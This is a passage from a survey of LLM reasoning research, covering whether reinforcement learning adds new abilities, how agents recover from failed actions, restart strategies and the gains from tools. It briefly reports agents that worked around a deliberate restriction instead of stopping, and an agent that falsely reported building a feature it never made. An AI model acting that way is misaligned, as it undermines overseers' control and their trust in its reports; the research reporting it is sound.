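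*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that base models could already produce the lines of reasoning used by their versions trained with reinforcement learning. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as this training went on. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new kinds of reasoning.

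Studies from 2026 found much the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the versions they started from, and divided the gains into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the starting model never solved in eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up. But all 20 models started from versions that could already reason at length, so the comparison doesn't show what the first round of reasoning training adds.

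In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a few words can account for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The training had raised a small Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The trained model's later choices contributed more than the opening, and inserting "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce their effect. Similarly, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

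The best argument on the other side is that new abilities can come from combining old ones. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), reinforcement learning improves small steps that a model can already do, which lets it build long solutions that it couldn't produce before. If a solution has 20 steps and training raises accuracy on each from 60% to 95%, the chance of getting the whole solution right rises from about one in 27,000 to 36%. Even in a test that allowed hundreds of attempts, the base model would almost certainly have failed every time.

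Both accounts can be right about different problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that reinforcement learning makes success more reliable where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour at the limit of the base model's abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that longer training could add modest real improvements. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. A base model gives almost any text some small probability, so whether it "could already" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

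An agent that gets one attempt at each step benefits greatly from reliability, whether training draws out existing abilities or builds new ones from them. The distinction matters more for forecasts. If training mostly draws out existing abilities, its gains should slow as models approach the limits of their pretraining, and further progress will need better base models. That limit is much less firm if training builds new abilities from old ones. Unused abilities already present in base models would also help explain why scores rose so quickly when reasoning models arrived.

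The evidence for the view that training draws out abilities the base model already has comes mainly from small and medium-sized models whose base versions anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the base versions of their frontier models, so outsiders can't compare the most heavily trained models with their base versions.

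## Changing approach after an action fails

An agent gets feedback that a model reasoning alone lacks, such as an error message, a failed test or a blocked web page. To recover from a failure, the agent has to notice it, find the cause, drop the old plan and form a different one. Current agents notice most explicit error messages but miss many wrong results that look normal. Even when a failure is obvious, they often misjudge its cause.

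### From a failure to a new plan

*ReflexGrad* (2025) gives a short example from ALFWorld, the household tasks described in text. An agent has to heat a tomato and put it in a cabinet:

1. The agent takes the tomato from the fridge and tries to heat it on the stove, which doesn't work in ALFWorld.
2. The scaffold, which scores progress after every step, sees four low scores in a row and starts a diagnosis.
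3. The diagnosis is that heating requires a microwave.
4. The agent drops the stove plan, heats the tomato in the microwave and puts it in the cabinet.

Each of these steps can fail separately. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, therefore measures four things after an error: whether the agent changes its next action, whether it fixes the problem by giving the same tool new inputs, whether it fixes the problem by switching to another tool or strategy, and whether it avoids repeating the failed action exactly. An agent can do well on the last measure by making trivial changes to a call it doesn't understand.

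Failed actions are common even in runs that succeed. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), frontier agents controlled robots on 12 benchmarks, and 55% of their successful runs included at least one failed action. The agents succeeded in 86% of runs with no failed action, 72% of those with one or two, and 49% of those with three or more. Harder tasks cause more failed actions, so these figures don't show how much each one lowers the chance of success.

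The same is true of coding. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) analysed 1,805 runs by eight models. Successful runs averaged 2.1 errors and failed runs 2.7, but agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful runs and 73.5% of those in failed runs. This comparison is partly circular, because an error the agent never fixes makes the run more likely to fail. Recovery also depended on the kind of error. Agents recovered from 96% of errors about permission to run a file, but from only 16% of failures to find a network address, which they usually had no means of fixing.

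### Which step fails most often

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing separately from recovery. He gave six models 24 tasks that required several tool calls, and introduced one fault per run:

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the expected state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 63% |
| Timeout | 92% | 60% |
| Missing tool | 91% | 40% |
| Renamed parameter | 91% | 59% |
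| Plausible wrong value | 59% | 60% |

The expected state is the one the same model reached in a separate run without a fault. Two fault-free runs reached the same state only 63% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly made recovery less likely. Wrong values had little effect on this measure, partly because they can change what the agent tells the user without changing what it does.

The six models were three reasoning models and their counterparts without reasoning. The reasoning models noticed faults 9 points less often, changed their next action 10 points more often, and recovered about as often. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every result, which made no difference.

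These models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer the strongest, but a newer one had the same weakness. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed when researchers altered what it was given. The runs covered 13 tasks, and the model succeeded on them without the changes. In 27 of the failed runs, it never remarked that anything might be wrong.

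Agents that notice a failure still have to find its cause. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line. While recovery was still possible, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed runs, so failing to respond in time was the most common problem. Repairing the wrong problem was the most wasteful. It accounted for 24% of failed runs but 39% of all wasted work, about twice as much waste per run as in other failed runs.

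An agent can also misdiagnose a bug without getting an error message. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 software bugs that no agent had solved, even though the fixes were simple. The best agents found the right file every time, but in 10 cases they treated a symptom or misjudged how much code to change. In one case, the plotting library matplotlib doubled the resolution of a saved figure when reloading it. The agent changed the display code in four files, while the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves figures. The repairs passed the agents' own tests, so nothing prompted the agents to look for another cause.

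The best evidence about frontier models comes from *LEAF* (2026), in which agents including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 directed robots through tasks with a hidden physical trap. After each attempt, the agents learned only whether it had succeeded. In one task they had to remove a transparent lid, and none did so in 36 attempts. In two others the failure was easy to see, such as an empty carton buckling under a load, but frontier agents still repeated the choice that caused it in about 90% of later attempts. New agents that were told the cause succeeded in 75% to 100% of runs, so the agents could carry out a better plan but hadn't worked out why the old one failed. The researchers designed these tasks around hidden causes, so agents probably repeat their mistakes less often in ordinary work.

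### Reflexion and its successors

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, an early method for learning from failed attempts. After a failure, the agent writes a lesson that it can read during the next attempt. Kraishan points out that the method assumes the agent has already detected that something went wrong.

Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested whether feedback about a failure helps more than simply trying again. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift and stack cubes. The researchers collected 252 failed first attempts and allowed five retries for each, resetting the scene every time:

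| Help given on each retry | Failures solved within five retries |
|---|---|
| Fixed advice for the task | 86.1% |
| Advice written for a different kind of failure | 86.1% |
| Advice that matches the failure | 85.3% |
| None | 68.3% |
| The failed program, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

Matching the advice to the failure had no detectable benefit, so the gain probably came from general tips about the task, such as gripping an object before lifting it. The model could have used these tips from the start. When the researchers added them to the first prompt and changed some of its wording, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%.

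In an earlier run, the model wrote its own critique of each failure, much as in Reflexion, and solved 56.0% of failures, fewer than with plain retries. The advice did not help a larger model, which solved 52 of 55 failures with or without it. On a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, advice to grip objects at the centre reduced recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

Developers can also train agents to recover from tool errors. Kraishan reports that the PALADIN project trained agents on examples with deliberately introduced errors, which raised their recovery rate from 24% to 90%.

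Another approach is to clear or summarise the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models produced exactly the same failed call on 19% of items when it was already in their context, compared with 0% before the attempt. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help, possibly because it had to quote the call. The paper recommends changing the context after a failure so that it no longer contains the failed action.

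Clearing the whole context does not reliably help, however. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) compared agents with and without a fresh context, using 20 attempts per condition. The fresh context changed how the runs failed and raised their cost, but it didn't raise success. A shorter context can also leave out useful information. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of day-long tasks from ByteDance, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context of 1 million tokens than with one of 200,000.

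Some scaffolds detect loops automatically. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes one for an agent that operates a phone. It records each screen with the action taken there, and reacts when a pair repeats, when an action leaves the screen unchanged, or when the agent cycles between a few screens. Detecting only exact repeats would miss much of the repetition. In Kraishan's experiment, agents made three or more identical calls in a row in less than 2% of runs with a fault, but called the same tool three times in a row in up to 22%. Some of those calls were sensible retries, which a detector that flagged repeated use of the same tool would have interrupted.

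A second agent can act as a critic, as in the Gemini Pokémon run. In *Sentry* (2026), the critic checks whether a repair fixed the specific failure that triggered it, and the system reuses notes from earlier successful recoveries. However, Albayaydh and colleagues concluded from their review that more scaffolding (extra components like these) doesn't consistently make agents more reliable.

### What five attempts are worth

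Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

Five attempts in one context usually achieve less than five independent ones, because earlier failures affect later attempts. The agent may repeat a recorded mistake, hold on to a wrong diagnosis or have to work around files it has damaged. If the first attempt has a 30% chance of success and each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a third, the chances are 30%, 20%, 13%, 9% and 6%. The agent then has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

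Fresh restarts avoid those problems, but repeated attempts at the same task still tend to have the same result, as they did on METR's tasks. If the 30% average comes from a 75% chance on 40% of tasks and no chance on the rest, five attempts solve only about 40% of tasks. On a scale from 0 (attempts at a task are independent) to 1 (they always have the same result), this example scores 0.64. Real coding tasks scored between 0.71 and 0.82 in *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 147,002 runs by four combinations of model and scaffold.

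Plain retries behaved more like independent attempts in Aphale and Singh's robot tests. The first attempt succeeded 19.3% of the time. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 66% of the time, and the measured rate was 68.3%, although the 19.3% and 68.3% figures come from different scenes.

The agent also needs a way to recognise success. If it makes five attempts at 30% each and picks one at random, its chance of delivering a correct result is still 30%. Suppose instead that it delivers the first result to pass a test that accepts 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. It then delivers a correct result 61% of the time, a wrong one 32% of the time, and nothing 7% of the time. A perfect test would raise the 61% to 83%.

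### Continuing or starting again

Restarting also throws away work. Srinivasan and colleagues used the recorded runs to calculate how each agent would have done with a total of 75,000 tokens per task. After 20,000 tokens, a predictor rated every run's chance of success, and a new attempt at the same task replaced each run in the lower-rated half.

| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved by continuing | Tasks solved with restarts |
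|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 46% | 42% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5, SWE-agent | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5, OpenHands | 27% | 20% |

Continuing a run solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and cut-off tested. Restarting usually did worse because the predictors could not identify early on which runs were going badly. At 20,000 tokens, they could identify hard tasks to some extent, but they were no better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task.

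A restart can work better if it keeps some of the earlier work. Srinivasan and colleagues describe another team's system that stopped unpromising runs of Qwen3.6-27B and restarted them. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new attempt kept the old one's code edits, but only to 66.8% when it started from nothing.

Returning to a point just before the mistake also helps. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks that agents had failed while operating a computer. Putting the agent back partway through its earlier run worked better than a full restart, especially when it had only a few more attempts. Agents rarely went back by themselves. When the researchers described the earlier state to a model and told it to restore that state, it succeeded more than ten times as often as agents left to recover without instructions. However, a clumsy attempt to go back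 could make matters worse.

On long tasks with detailed feedback, agents gain from experience. *EdgeBench* compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with six separate two-hour runs on each of 17 tasks. On average, the continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the six short runs scored 36.1. The scoring counted the best result in both cases, so the agent's ability to recognise a successful attempt can't explain the difference.

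In one *EdgeBench* task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 clearly improved on its best score. When direct repairs stopped helping, the agent split the problem into smaller ones and searched for a solution to each. Later, feedback on the separate parts showed that one was far behind, and working on that part brought the biggest gain of the run. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps, but the average over all 134 tasks followed a smooth curve.

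Newer models also gain more from feedback. On 18 tasks where models had similar first scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much over the next two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). A larger share of later models' submissions improved their scores, so more attempts alone don't explain the larger gains. But scores run from 0 to 100, so gains on these tasks can't keep growing at that rate for long.

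### Taking over failed work

These comparisons favour continuing partly because many of the runs were still on course to succeed. Continuing is much harder when the earlier work has failed. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a benchmark that starts agents from failed attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks by a weaker model, GPT-4o mini.

The five models tested averaged 26.3% from a clean start and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. Some of this drop comes from the choice of tasks, since Recovery-Bench includes only those that GPT-4o mini failed. The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet was first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third on Recovery-Bench. GPT-5 came first on Recovery-Bench after scoring a below-average 20.2% from a clean start.

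Letta also varied what the new agent could see. Agents that inherited only the changed files and settings did worse than agents that started clean. They did worse still when given a summary of the failed actions, and worst when given the full history. This fits the evidence that models copy mistakes in their context.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, made a fairer comparison by testing each agent on the same tasks from both starting points. An earlier agent had declared its work finished, although hidden tests still failed. The new agent received the original request and the unfinished work, but nothing told it that the work was wrong. These are the success rates on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks:

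| Agent | Clean start | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Qwen rose from last to second, and Gemini fell from first to third. On the study's Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-6 Sol came first from both starting points, but its score fell from 71.4% to 36.5%.

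The inherited work looked nearly finished, and the typical example on DeepSWE already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Agents always inspected it but tended to treat it as correct and didn't compare it closely with the request. In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. No agent discarded the inherited changes and started over. In one run, Gemini left every file unchanged and reported that it had built the requested feature, although it could pass all 11 failing tests from a clean start.

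GPT-6 Sol was better at noticing the defect. Li and colleagues sampled 30 of its failed runs and found that it had identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11. Three of the other agents did so in at most two of 30. Both studies suggest that scores from clean starts poorly predict how well an agent can take over failed work, though each study compared only five models.

### When the winning strategy stops working

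An approach can also fail after working well for some time. Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study how people respond when this happens. The participant matches cards by colour, shape or number and hears only whether each match is right. After a series of correct matches, the rule changes without warning. Psychologists call it a perseverative error when someone keeps using the old rule.

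*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave language models a text version of a card-sorting test with 102 cards. The instructions told the models that the rule would change, but all of them still scored well below people. They kept applying the old rule just as often after more turns under a new one, so the feedback wasn't helping them adapt. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with models that can process images. The two studies, which both appeared before GPT-5, used different models and versions of the test, so the result may depend heavily on the set-up.

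*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) introduced a harder version with four possible rules. The model has 96 guesses to complete eight rounds, each ending after five correct matches in a row. That leaves an average of seven guesses per round to find the new rule. Some versions add cards that fit more than one rule, so a correct match doesn't always reveal which rule applies.

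Tools can also change, as when a service removes a function or renames a parameter. In Kraishan's experiment, agents usually coped with a renamed parameter, where the error message identified the problem, but often failed when they had to replace a missing tool. Experience may even hinder agents, since *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that experienced agents fail in cases where novices succeed.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 are more encouraging. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined 119 successful runs by models with a scaffold. The models corrected 451 of their 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and recovered from 728 of 822 failed attempts to reach a goal. The analysis covers only successful runs, so it overstates how often models recover in general, but it does show that they can revise a theory repeatedly within one game.

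### Knowing when to stop

Persistence helps an agent get past ordinary errors, but it can do harm when the obstacle is a deliberate limit. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported agents that worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and introduced faults, some of which the models could not fix without outside help. In 98.6% of the runs that needed help, the agent gathered enough evidence to know that it did. Agents across the benchmark had enough evidence after seven or eight steps on average, but a third of the runs that needed help continued until they reached a limit, usually 80 steps.

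A tool for asking a person for help reduced that share from 34.0% to 6.7%. The improvement was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. For Qwen, the researchers added a program that recognised the evidence and prompted the model to review the remaining work. On a separate set of tasks, Qwen's success rate after the fault had been fixed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The help tool also led a few agents to give up on temporary faults that would have cleared if they had tried again.

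## What tools add, and how much is due to the setup

Tools help most when a task requires something a model can't reliably do in text, such as carrying out thousands of exact steps or supplying a fact it never learned. On those tasks, a tool can raise the success rate from near zero to near 100%. On many others, it adds a few percentage points or nothing. Similarly, a scaffold that leaves out something the model needs, such as its own notes, can drastically lower its score, but scaffolds that provide what it needs tend to give similar results.

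### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks for 48,271 × 9,306 and the scaffold offers a tool that runs Python code.

1. The scaffold puts a description of the tool into the context. In *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language, a list of inputs with their types, and the code that does the work. To make a call, the model needs only the first three.
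2. The model writes the tool's name and the inputs, which here are a line of Python. In the format used in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), it puts them between two markers so that the scaffold can find the request.
3. The scaffold reads the request and runs the code.
4. The scaffold adds the result, 449,209,926, to the context as text. The model continues from there and either answers or makes another call.

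The model doesn't run tools itself, so it can request one that doesn't exist, just as it can write a false sentence. *The Reasoning Trap* reports that strengthening a model's reasoning made invented tool use more common. Tool descriptions also take up context. Forty descriptions of 250 tokens each use 10,000 tokens before any work begins.

### From ReAct to coding agents

- October 2022: ReAct, from Princeton University and Google, has a model alternate between written thoughts and actions, such as looking up a Wikipedia page. Agent loops still follow this pattern.
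- February 2023: Meta's Toolformer learns to insert calls to a calculator or a search engine into its own text. Its training keeps a call only if the result makes the following words easier to predict.
- March 2023: OpenAI announces plugins that connect ChatGPT to outside services, the web and a Python interpreter.
- October 2024: Anthropic releases a test version of computer use, in which Claude looks at screenshots, moves the mouse and types.
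- November 2024: Anthropic publishes the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting tools to models. Developers can write a connection once and use it in many applications.
- 2025 and 2026: coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files, run commands and test the results.

### Four separate gains

"With tools" can mean several things, and each helps for a different reason.

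- **Exact computation.** An interpreter carries out every step correctly, however many there are.
- **Missing information.** A search can supply a fact that is too recent or too obscure for the model to have learned.
- **Lasting memory.** Notes in a file remain available after the scaffold has cut the context. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), models playing a long detective game kept a table of the remaining possibilities. It improved their play, though the effect differed between the two models. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) studied recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. With a tool for searching the earlier text, they could follow logical links through networks of 1,000 points, far beyond their training examples.
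- **Feedback.** Running a program or a test shows the model whether its work is right, which is the starting point for the recovery methods described above.

A coding agent gets all four at once, so its success can't show which one mattered. Puzzles can separate them better.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

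M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

A program can implement this rule in about five lines and print all 32,767 moves for 15 disks almost instantly. A model that writes out the moves itself has to get every one right. The table assumes ten tokens per move and an accuracy of 99.9% on each.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
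| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

For an even chance with 15 disks, a model could make no more than one mistake in about 47,000 moves.

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one such failure. The small model Qwen3-4B had to list the 127 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, and it got the first 22 right. The 23rd put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. The model then listed 40 more invalid moves and wrote that every disk had reached the last peg.

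### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to argue in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a fundamental limit. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without tools. The reasoning models could solve larger puzzles than their counterparts without reasoning, but on the Tower of Hanoi their accuracy also fell to nearly zero once there were about eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference.

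Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. He pointed out that the largest puzzles needed more tokens than the models could produce. He also showed that some cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and with six or more pairs, a boat that holds three can't get everyone across. Lawsen then asked four models to write a program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In the few trials he ran, they were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

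The token limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks, where the full list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but the model still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, which shows that a longer solution is not necessarily harder to find.

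Not every tool helped. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 a tool that moved one disk per call, blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution, mostly because they fell into loops. The study ran each test only once, but its result makes sense. The tool kept track of the disks but left all the decisions to the model, whereas an interpreter takes over the decisions too.

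In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for notes. With these tools, reasoning models outperformed their non-reasoning counterparts on Apple's puzzles at various levels of difficulty. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), researchers at Pfizer, called Apple's result an "agentic gap", meaning that the models lacked a way to act on what they knew.

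Much of the dispute arises because Apple tested whether a model can carry out a long procedure in text, while Lawsen tested whether it knows the procedure. In Apple's test, giving the model the procedure didn't help, so the weak point was carrying it out. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a correct program shows good recall but is weak evidence of planning in an unfamiliar puzzle. A model that can write and run the program is still enough for someone who only wants a solution.

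A scaffold can also make the written steps reliable without any program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The scaffold asked for one move at a time, discarded suspicious-looking replies, and had the model answer repeatedly until one move led the others by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

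1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ).

If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of getting through all the moves without a mistake, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. The method works because each step is small and the scaffold is programmed in advance to divide up the task, but few real jobs come already divided this way.

Estimates of how far models can get without such help vary widely. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 conference paper, puts the limit for exact work in text at roughly 19 to 31 steps. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 in Apple's ten-disk puzzle, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps of addition in Sinha and colleagues' test. The limit evidently depends on the task and the model.

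### Do tools enlarge the set of solvable problems?

Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that tools let models solve some problems they couldn't solve before. They start from the view that reinforcement learning on text alone mainly makes a model's existing solutions more likely. They argue that a tool adds solutions the model had practically no chance of producing without it.

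Their proof imagines a problem whose solution includes a random string of m bits, held in a black box outside the model. A model with access to the box can ask for the string. A model without it has to guess, so for any such solution

chance without the tool = chance with the tool × 2⁻ᵐ.

If m is 20 and the model succeeds half the time with the tool, it succeeds about once in two million attempts without it. A model also doesn't have to use its tools, so in principle having them never makes a solution impossible.

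Lin and Xu use the black box to represent information the model lacks. Their argument about computation is based on the number of tokens needed instead. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while checking each number in text takes at least ten million. For any token limit, some problems are too large to work through in text, but a program that solves them still fits within the limit.

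They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard problems. On 15.4% of the problems, it succeeded at least once while the text-only model never did. The reverse was true on 1.8%. The advantage was largest where a standard algorithm applied, but it was still about nine percentage points on problems that depended mostly on insight, partly because the model used code to test guesses. In one case it derived a candidate value from a simple example, checked it numerically on others, and then tried to prove it.

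The experiment is less conclusive than the proof. Lin and Xu label the text-only model as plain Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain may come from the tool-using model's extra training and not from the interpreter. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer also favoured short programs. The proof itself shows only that a tool makes a solution possible, and a model may still not try using it.

Image-reading agents often make tool calls that add nothing. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two small agents that write code to crop, enlarge or measure pictures. One agent was asked what a glove in a street-food photograph was made of, and it wrote code that only reloaded the photograph. A model without tools answered correctly straight away.

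At least one of two alternatives without tools also solved 93% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those that Thyme solved. One alternative was the same agent, instructed not to use code, and the other was a text-only model trained on similar material. The side without tools had two chances at each problem, so these figures somewhat understate what tools add. But tools also showed little net benefit when each agent was compared only with itself. Among the examples where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, tool use corrected a wrong answer in 9.3% and spoiled a right one in 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

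Guo and colleagues also kept DeepEyesV2's tool calls but blanked out the results. On everyday photographs, 90% of the answers matched the normal run in whether they were right or wrong. When the researchers kept the results and removed the calls, 83% matched, the same as with no tools. Writing the code seems to have influenced the answers more than running it did. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found related problems across six models, and a minority of well-judged calls accounted for most of the improvement.

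These results are consistent with Lin and Xu. An agent often gains little from cropping a photograph because it already has the whole image, but a program that checks ten million cases does something the model could not have done in text.

### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions, written so that a quick web search won't answer them. Anthropic tests its models on it with and without tools. A web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which copies part of the April 2026 system card (the report Anthropic publishes with a new model), gives the scores for Claude Mythos Preview. The website Tabbit reproduces Anthropic's scores for three later models. The last column shows the gain from tools as a share of the questions the model missed without them.

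| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | 57.8% | 63.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 56.6% | 63.6% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 60.9% | 65.0% | 10% |

On balance, tools therefore recovered between a tenth and a fifth of the questions the models missed without them. Fable 5.1 gained least because it answered more questions without tools, while its score with tools hardly rose. Small differences between rows mean little. The AI Stats leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 64.5% with tools, a figure from Anthropic's launch table that is 0.7 points higher than the later one.

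For Mythos Preview, "with tools" meant web search, page downloads, code execution and automatic summaries of the context, with up to three million tokens per question. The gain therefore reflects the combined effect of information, computation, memory and a larger token budget. A model with web access might also find the answers online, so Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another model check every transcript, and marked the answer wrong in confirmed cases.

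Differences between models can be larger than the gain from tools. According to the software company Vellum, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, less than Fable 5.1 scored without them. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests, so differences in setup may explain part of that gap.

In competition mathematics, easier tests no longer leave much room for tools to improve scores. GPT-5 had already reached 91% on OTIS Mock AIME in August 2025, so a tool could have added at most nine points. Tools can add more on harder problems. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) used 1,679 problems where code helps but isn't enough. A Python interpreter raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. However, the reasoning became shallower, and it was less coherent the more often a model called the tool. Models tended to use the program's output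 in place of an argument.

Checking cases with a program can suggest a pattern that is false. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a program that checks only those 40 cases would suggest that it always does. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A benchmark that marks only final answers gives the same credit for a correct answer guessed from a pattern as for one that was proved.

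Web research depends far more on tools, but the model also has to know how to use them. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Web access raised the score of GPT-4o, which couldn't plan a search, only from 0.6% to 1.9%. The reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without browsing, and Deep Research, an agent that OpenAI had trained for this kind of search, scored 51.5%.

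### What a model can do without writing anything down

A chain of thought is a kind of scratchpad, and models can also be tested without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies METR's method to models that must answer at once, without a chain of thought or tools. It uses tests from *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study that put GPT-5.5's time horizon at about 3 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

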